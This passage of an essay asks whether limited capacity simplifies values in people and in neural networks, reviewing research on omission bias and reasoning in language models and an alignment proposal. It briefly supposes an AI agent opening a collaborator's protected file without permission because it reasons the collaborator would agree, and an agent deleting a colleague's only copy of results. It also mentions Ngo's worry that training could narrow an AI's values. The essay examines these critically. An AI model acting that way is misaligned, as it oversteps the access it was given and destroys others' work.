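Political opinions allow a more direct test of unity, because researchers can ask the same people about many issues and see how well their answers fit together. In *The nature of belief systems in mass publics*, Converse (1964) called this fit "constraint". A person's opinions are constrained to the extent that we can predict the others from one of them. If an American in Converse's time opposed expanding Social Security, one might guess that he also opposed federal aid to education and steeply progressive income taxes.

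Constraint can make opinions much shorter to describe. Ten yes-or-no questions have 1,024 possible sets of answers. If a woman's answers are unrelated, we have to list all ten, but if she always takes the conservative side, we can call her a conservative. That label tells us her answers only if we already know which side is conservative on each issue. She had to learn that too, so her opinions may be short to state and still require a lot of political knowledge.

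Political scientists have disagreed about how greater knowledge affects this structure. Lupton, Myers and Thornton describe the two sides in *Political Sophistication and the Dimensionality of Elite and Mass Political Attitudes, 1980-2004*. Some scholars think more complex political thinking ties a person's opinions to a single ideological dimension, such as the line from liberal to conservative. Others think it produces several dimensions, as when someone is liberal about marriage and conservative about taxes for separate reasons.

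For the United States, the evidence favours a single dimension. Lupton (2015), in *A Comparison of the Structure of Elite and Mass Political Attitudes*, analysed surveys of delegates to the Democratic and Republican national conventions and of the general public between 1980 and 2004. The delegates' opinions fitted one liberal-conservative dimension, and so did their preferences about almost every item in the federal budget. Most citizens' opinions did not fit a single dimension, but those of the most politically sophisticated citizens, judged by their interest, involvement and knowledge, had the same structure as the delegates'.

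At first sight, this supports the idea that thinking about one's opinions unifies them, as does an experiment by William McGuire that Converse describes. McGuire scattered the premises and conclusions of a few logical arguments through a long questionnaire, without telling the students that any of the questions were connected. When they answered again a week later, they contradicted themselves less. Apparently, considering related questions close together was enough to make them adjust their answers.

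But removing contradictions is different from deriving everything from one principle, and logic explains very little of how political opinions fit together. A voter contradicts herself if she wants more government spending, lower revenue and a healthier budget balance, but she can consistently support gun control and low taxes, even if few politicians do. Converse gives the example of the Shakers, a religious community that, like the Amish, dressed plainly and withdrew from the outside world. They didn't share the Amish distrust of technology, however, and they prized labour-saving inventions and built an early washing machine.

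Converse thought that the main sources of constraint were social. A very small number of people combine ideas into a system, and others learn the ideas as a package. Most learn which ideas go together but not why. He expected a large majority of Americans to know that communists were atheists, but doubted that more than a quarter would try to explain the connection.

Later changes in American opinion fit this account. Jewitt and Goren (2016) found that ideologically engaged Americans had become better able to organise their opinions from left to right since 1980, as debate between politicians became more polarised. Human mental capacity can't have changed much in that time, but the packages of positions that politicians offered became clearer.

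Coppock and Green (2022) found that political elites' opinions went together at any one time, but a change in one opinion didn't lead to matching changes in the others. If a single value supported all of a politician's opinions, we might expect them to move together when that value changed, but not when she learned a new fact about one policy. For example, she could oppose a particular welfare programme after learning that it doesn't work, without caring any less about the poor. Coppock and Green suggest that elites may hold consistent opinions partly because they are more likely than other people to be scolded for inconsistency.

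People whose opinions fit one dimension may also hold several separate values. A loyal party member may care separately about religious freedom, low taxes and a strong army, and her opinions will fit one dimension as long as her party supports all three. A new issue on which no party has taken a position would be a better test. If sophisticated citizens derive their opinions from a broad principle, those who share it should mostly agree about the new issue before any politician takes a side. If they learn their opinions as a package, they should disagree until their leaders take a side.

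### Value capture

People can also acquire simpler values with hardly any thought. The philosopher Nguyen (2024), in *Value Capture*, describes how this happens:

1. A person has rich or subtle values, or is still working out what she values.
2. Her surroundings offer a simplified version of one of them, often as a number.
3. She adopts that version unchanged, and it comes to dominate her decisions in that part of her life.

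Nguyen describes a couple, John and Shelley, who went on a long European holiday with one of his relatives. The couple wore Fitbits, which count steps. They wouldn't go to the opera because it involved too little walking, and they cancelled dinners when they hadn't reached their daily targets. Nguyen guesses that they never consciously decided that steps mattered more than art or friendship.

Using a step count leads to value capture only when a person stops judging the target by anything else. A woman who wants to feel stronger and less clumsy may aim for 10,000 steps a day because the target is easy to follow. If she asks every few months whether the walking is helping, and is willing to change or drop the target, she is still guided by her original value. A moral heuristic can likewise save effort without changing what a person cares about.

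Value capture could explain how simplified methods lead to simplified values, which the argument from limited minds doesn't explain. It isn't clear that Simon's playground administrators simplified their values in this way, but Converse mentions a miser who did, for whom money has become an end rather than a means.

A person's description of her values may not reveal the change. Nguyen describes an academic who would say throughout her career that she values truth and understanding, but who has come to judge each article by its citations and the journal's rank, and writes more of whatever scores well. Nguyen calls this application capture. A survey of her values would not detect it, so researchers would have to look at her decisions, such as whether she abandons an important question when few people would cite work on it.

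Limited capacity explains part of the appeal of simple, ready-made values. Nguyen accepts that people need simple targets in daily life, and that a ready-made value spares them the slow and sometimes painful work of deciding what they care about. But limited capacity doesn't explain why so many people adopt the same target, or why that target is steps rather than the pleasure of paddling across a quiet lake. A mass-produced device can easily count steps. Large institutions likewise need measures that stay stable, work across many departments, and mean the same thing to people unfamiliar with local circumstances.

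Nguyen's main example is a magazine's ranking of American law schools, which the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder studied. Before the rankings, schools had different missions, such as legal research, corporate law or serving poor communities, and choosing between them often made applicants think about what kind of lawyer they wanted to be. Afterwards, most applicants seemed to want the highest-ranked school that would take them. Many schools gave up their distinctive missions because they lost donations and applicants when they fell in the rankings.

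Some applicants had practical reasons to follow the rankings, since employers cared about them too. But Espeland and Sauder concluded from online discussions that most applicants cared about the rankings for their own sake. Applicants also had limited time and attention before the rankings existed, yet they managed to choose among schools with many different aims, so the new pressure came from outside.

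Institutions can also be captured by a simple measure, even when they have staff to think about complicated goals. The United Nations publishes an index that ranks countries by quality of life, and issued it with a long report explaining that a single number grossly oversimplifies quality of life. Governments mostly ignored the report and worked to improve their rank, although no concrete reward depended on it. A government can employ hundreds of people to study quality of life, so a lack of capacity is at best part of the explanation. But it needs a result that busy voters and foreign journalists can understand, so other people's limited attention may still matter.

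An experiment could help separate the two kinds of pressure. Researchers could ask equally busy people to pursue a fitness target for a year. Half would choose their own private target, and half would follow a standard score that their friends could see. At the end, the researchers would hide the scores and show everyone convincing evidence that their target no longer improves their health. Anyone who had used the target only as a means to better health should drop it. If people in both groups kept pursuing their targets, a simple target would seem enough to change what people care about. If only those with the standard score kept going, the public measure would be the more likely cause.

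## How much of this carries over to artificial neural networks?

An artificial neural network is a program that computes its outputs with adjustable numbers called parameters, which training changes to improve the outputs. These networks are limited, as human minds are, but that alone doesn't show that they will simplify their values because people simplify.

In *Value systematization*, Ngo starts from the same comparison and draws nearly the opposite conclusion. He is discussing the fear that an advanced AI might end up caring only about something absurdly simple, such as making as many copies as possible of a tiny molecular shape. His argument goes roughly like this:

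1. Human brains are much more constrained in size and data than artificial networks.
2. So advanced AI systems probably won't need simplicity as much as people do to match human abilities.
3. So they will probably be at least as reluctant as people to give up the values they have for much simpler ones.

Ngo gives no figures, but he is clearly right about data. Someone who heard 150 words a minute for a million hours, which is longer than a lifetime, would hear 9 billion words, while developers train large language models on trillions. It's less clear whether he is right about size, because a brain has roughly 100 trillion connections, about 250 times the 397 billion parameters of Alibaba's language model Qwen3.5-397B. But a connection isn't equivalent to a parameter, and developers can enlarge a network but not a brain.

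Both arguments assume that scarcity simplifies people's values. If people instead need spare time and attention to unify their values, a machine with plenty of both might unify its values more than people do, contrary to what Ngo expects.

### Matching the resources

| Human resource | Closest counterpart in a language model | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Time to think | Computation per answer | Developers can change it with a setting |
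| Working memory | Context length, the amount of text the model can process at once | It can hold a whole book, while people hold a few items |
| Long-term storage | Parameters | Developers choose the number |
| Personal experience | Training data | Most of it records other people's experience |
| Culture | Human text in the training data | The model gets culture and experience from the same source |

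A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and does about the same amount of computation for each, so it does more computation if it writes out reasoning before its answer. Many recent models have a setting that turns this reasoning on or off.

The experiments on hurry and distraction are relevant to the first two rows of the table. A student who has to watch for the digit 5 has less attention to spare for a few minutes, but she keeps what she has learned. Similarly, turning off a model's reasoning doesn't change its parameters. Neither experiment shows what would happen to a person with half the long-term memory or a network with half the parameters.

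These experiments are even weaker evidence about what training selects. Training adjusts the parameters to improve the outputs on the training examples. A network may learn a short rule because it scores well or is easy for training to find, even if the network has room for a much longer one.

The experiments on learning are a closer match to neural networks, but they don't all suggest that limits lead to short rules. People who learned while holding letters in memory often judged new figures by their resemblance to old ones, a method that takes longer to state than a rule that adds up features. A network with billions of parameters but little computation per answer might also do better by storing many cases than by applying a principle.

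### Omission bias

One of Sunstein's moral heuristics is that harmful acts are worse than harmful omissions. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) looked for this preference in language models in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*. Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* that the researchers gave 13 moral dilemmas to 285 Americans and four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. The models had a stronger preference for inaction than the people did. They also tended to answer "no" however the question was worded, so rewording it could reverse their advice. In an earlier version of the paper, Cheung and colleagues noted that GPT-4o did not show this tendency to answer "no".

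The last of their four studies compared versions of one model, Llama 3.1. The version trained only to predict text showed neither bias, nor did a version trained further on data from psychology experiments. The version trained to be a chatbot showed both. Chatbot training changes the parameters' values but not their number, so a shortage of storage can't explain the difference. Maier attributes both biases to training based on what the company and its users considered good behaviour in a chatbot. However, a model that has only learned to predict text may answer questions erratically, which would hide a bias.

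If capacity matters, smaller models should show more omission bias than larger ones, and Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) found in *OMIT the Action* that they do. They wrote two versions of each of 218 dilemmas. In one dilemma, a driver has hit a deer, and a friend can end its suffering. In the first version, the question is whether to have the friend kill the deer. In the second, the friend is about to kill it, and the question is whether to stop him. Someone who answers "no" both times lets the deer suffer in the first version and die in the second, so she is choosing inaction rather than a particular outcome. The table shows how often models answered "no" both times.

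| Model family | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 55.0% (12 billion parameters) | 29.8% (27 billion) |
| Llama 3.1 | 49.1% (8 billion) | 11.0% (70 billion) |
| Qwen3.5 | 27.4% (9 billion) | 16.5% (27 billion) |

Answering "no" to everything requires no information about the deer, so it is the simplest possible policy. Of all the evidence from language models, this comes closest to showing that less capacity leads to simpler moral judgments. But Lee and colleagues point out that the larger models may also have had different training. And because "no" always means doing nothing in these dilemmas, a small model that merely favoured the word "no" would get the same score. Cheung and colleagues had found such a tendency.

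The percentages also overstate how common the bias is, because Lee and colleagues selected dilemmas on which a language model gave conflicting answers when it played five kinds of moral philosopher. The eight models in their main test showed omission bias on an average of 30% of these dilemmas, but on only 17% of a random sample from the full collection.

### Turning the reasoning on

*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) reports the closest machine equivalent of an experiment on time pressure. Madur gave 100 moral scenarios to five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with reasoning on and with it off or at its minimum. He asked each question three times in each setting and took the majority verdict.

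Reasoning changed the verdict on 1% to 9% of the scenarios, depending on the model. The models also had to name the ethical theory behind each answer, and this label changed on 9% to 19%. Some of these changes may be noise, because even with the same setting, the three repeats gave different verdicts on up to 7 scenarios and different labels on up to 22.

The models did not converge on one theory when they reasoned. DeepSeek-V3.1 called its answers utilitarian slightly more often, while GPT-5.5 used both the utilitarian and deontological labels more often. The other three hardly changed. But average reasoning length ranged from 33 tokens per answer for Claude to 2,639 for Qwen, so we can infer little from Claude's stable verdicts about the effect of longer reasoning.

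Madur also wrote ten cases in three versions each, which differed in details such as a person's nationality or religion. DeepSeek gave inconsistent verdicts on three of the ten cases without reasoning and on one with reasoning. GPT-5.5 and Qwen each went from two inconsistent cases to one. If such small differences are real, these models used these details as an extra cue when they had less computation. Similarly, people under cognitive load judged harm more leniently if the victim belonged to another group.

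Other researchers have compared different models. In 2025, Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl reported that o1-mini, an OpenAI model that reasons before it answers, was more utilitarian about the trolley cases than GPT-4o, which doesn't. Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, repeated the test with four models and several wordings. These are the results when the prompt described the case in full:

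| Model | Reasons before answering | Would divert the trolley | Would push the man |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | No | 100% | 0% |
| o3-mini | Yes | 100% | 71% |
| o3 | Yes | 94% | 43% |

The models that didn't reason made the sharpest distinction between the two cases, while the reasoning models came closer to applying one rule to both. This pattern depends on the wording, though it seems to resemble a philosopher unifying her values after long thought. When Himmelreich asked whether pushing was "morally permissible", GPT-4o-mini answered yes 92% of the time and o3 only 9%. Even with identical wording, the share of GPT-4o's answers that favoured diverting the trolley fell from 30% to 14% in nine days. Oh and Demberg (2025) found in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* that changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" was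 enough to alter models' judgments.

The content of a model's reasoning may matter more than the amount. Lee and colleagues tried four prompts on eight models. Asking for step-by-step reasoning cut the average rate of omission bias from 30% to 14%, but raised the rate of answering "yes" both times from 6% to 14%. Omission bias rose to 40% when the models had to give a tentative answer and then argue against it, and to 57% when they had to give a tentative answer and then imagine the case with the default reversed. Lee and colleagues suspect that a model that commits to an answer early then rationalises it, much as Haidt thinks people do.

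With the fourth prompt, models had to state a general moral principle before answering, and omission bias fell to 21% on average. The rate fell from 11% to 1% in the larger Llama model but rose from 49% to 90% in the smaller one, so extra reasoning can make a small model's answers even simpler.

*Principled Under Pressure* (2026) describes a test on two models whose choices often departed from their own moral judgments. Thinking about what was at stake brought their choices closer to those judgments than restating the situation at the same length did, so the extra computation can't be the whole explanation. One of the models rarely finished its reasoning within the limit, and the researchers had to force a decision partway through.

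More reasoning can also lead to a simpler decision. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) asked models from seven families to choose between patients. The models opted for a random choice 88% of the time with reasoning on and 81.5% with it off, and two of the families accounted for most of the increase. A random choice uses no facts about either patient, but the models may have weighed those facts before settling on a lottery because it seemed fair, so the decision doesn't show how much they considered.

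### Heuristics learned from human text

A model may follow a human heuristic because people wrote it down. Suppose millions of busy people tell friends who ask for advice that it is safer not to get involved. A network with ample capacity that learned to predict these replies would learn the rule too, even though it had no need to save effort. *Cross-linguistic patterns of cognitive biases in large language models* attributes models' biases partly to training data that comes from people, and *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* describes such biases as pervasive in language.

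A model can also amplify patterns in its training data. According to *Like humans, language models demonstrate face-to-character biases*, GPT-4o and other models were more biased than people when they judged competence from faces, possibly because they amplified a bias in that data. So a model's being more biased than people is poor evidence that it has less capacity.

Training networks of different sizes on the same text is one way to separate the effects of limited capacity from those of imitation. If limited capacity produces a heuristic, the heuristic should weaken as the networks grow. If the networks are imitating people, it should remain, because a larger network can imitate them more accurately. The results on omission bias don't fully fit either explanation. The bias was weaker in larger models, but it was absent from the Llama model that had only learned to predict human text and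 present in a chatbot with the same number of parameters.

Researchers could avoid the problem by training networks on invented moral cases instead of human text. They could choose a complicated pattern of correct verdicts and train networks of several sizes on examples. If the small networks learned only a short rule while the large ones learned the exceptions, limited capacity would be the obvious explanation. Binz and his colleagues did something similar for non-moral choices, and their networks learned human-like heuristics when training penalised long descriptions.

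### Cheap rules by design

Developers could also teach AI systems to economise on purpose. In *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, Levine, Franklin and colleagues propose that an AI should aim at what everyone affected would agree to, but use cheap rules for routine cases and more costly reasoning for unusual or important ones. They suggest that it choose its method $m$ by solving

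$$\max_{m} \; E\Big[\prod_i \Delta u_i(x_m) - C(m, x_m)\Big]$$

Here $x_m$ is the arrangement the method leads to, and $\Delta u_i$ is how much person $i$ gains from it. Multiplying everyone's gains gives the product that Nash's bargaining solution maximises. The cost $C$ includes computation, the complexity of storing a rule, and the expense of asking people what they want.

For example, an AI agent may need a protected file that belongs to a research collaborator it can't reach. It could follow the rule against opening other people's files without permission, or it could simulate a negotiation and conclude that the collaborator would agree because the work benefits them both.

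Levine, Franklin and colleagues tested this on 240 cases of this kind. One of their prompts told models to choose between rules and simulated bargaining based on the stakes and how unusual the case was. With this prompt, models used rules more on the easy cases and bargaining more on the hard ones. They wrote less than models that always bargained and were more accurate than models that always followed rules. But the researchers chose the correct answers themselves, and for the hard cases they used the answer that bargaining should give. The nearly perfect scores of the models that always bargained therefore show that they carried out the method well, not that it gives morally better answers.

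My main objection is that an AI has to recognise an unusual case before it can decide to think about it. Suppose an agent is clearing old files from a shared drive, and one of them is the only copy of a colleague's results. Unless the agent opens that file, the case looks routine and it applies the rule, but opening every file would lose the savings that the rule was supposed to provide. The test cases avoided this problem by stating the important facts in the prompt. Levine, Franklin and colleagues accept that learning to choose a method is a central challenge, and suggest rewarding systems for both accuracy and economy. That could teach an agent the usual signs of an exception, but would teach it little about exceptions too rare to appear in training.

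Like the human version of the theory, the proposal would simplify an agent's methods and leave its standard alone.

### Would a limited network simplify its values?

The best case for expecting this to carry over to neural networks rests on how they learn, not on time pressure. No network can store a separate verdict for every possible situation, so it has to generalise from its examples. The theory of policy compression also applies to machines as well as people. Training seems to favour simplicity too. Ngo mentions grokking, in which a network that has stopped improving on its training examples suddenly gets much better at new ones after further training. The standard explanation is that deep learning favours simple solutions that generalise well. Developers often strengthen this tendency with weight decay, which penalises large parameters.

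Ngo also describes how training could narrow a value, which he calls value concretization. Suppose an AI has learned to value acquiring resources, and its developers then train it only in settings where money is the sole resource. Valuing money would earn just as much reward, and if that value is simpler to represent, it may replace the broader one. This would change what the AI cares about, and the experiments on hurry never showed such a change in people.

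The strongest argument against inferring from people to networks is that all of this is evidence about networks, and the human research adds very little to it. The inference would require showing that a shortage of some resource, such as time or attention, simplifies people's values and that networks have the same shortage. Most of the human experiments restricted time or attention. The effects on verdicts were small or inconsistent, and developers can give a model more time whenever they are willing to pay for it. Public scores contributed at least as much as limited memory to some of the clearest examples of people adopting simpler values, such as the applicants who came to care about law school rankings.

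Even strong pressure to keep a network simple might not simplify its values. Ngo points out that an agent with simpler values may need more complicated strategies to pursue them. Suppose a network needs 10 units of storage for a list of ordinary values and 90 for the strategies for pursuing them. Storing "maximise welfare" instead might take only 1 unit, but if the strategies for maximising welfare take 120, the total rises from 100 to 121. A network short of storage would then do better to keep the longer list.
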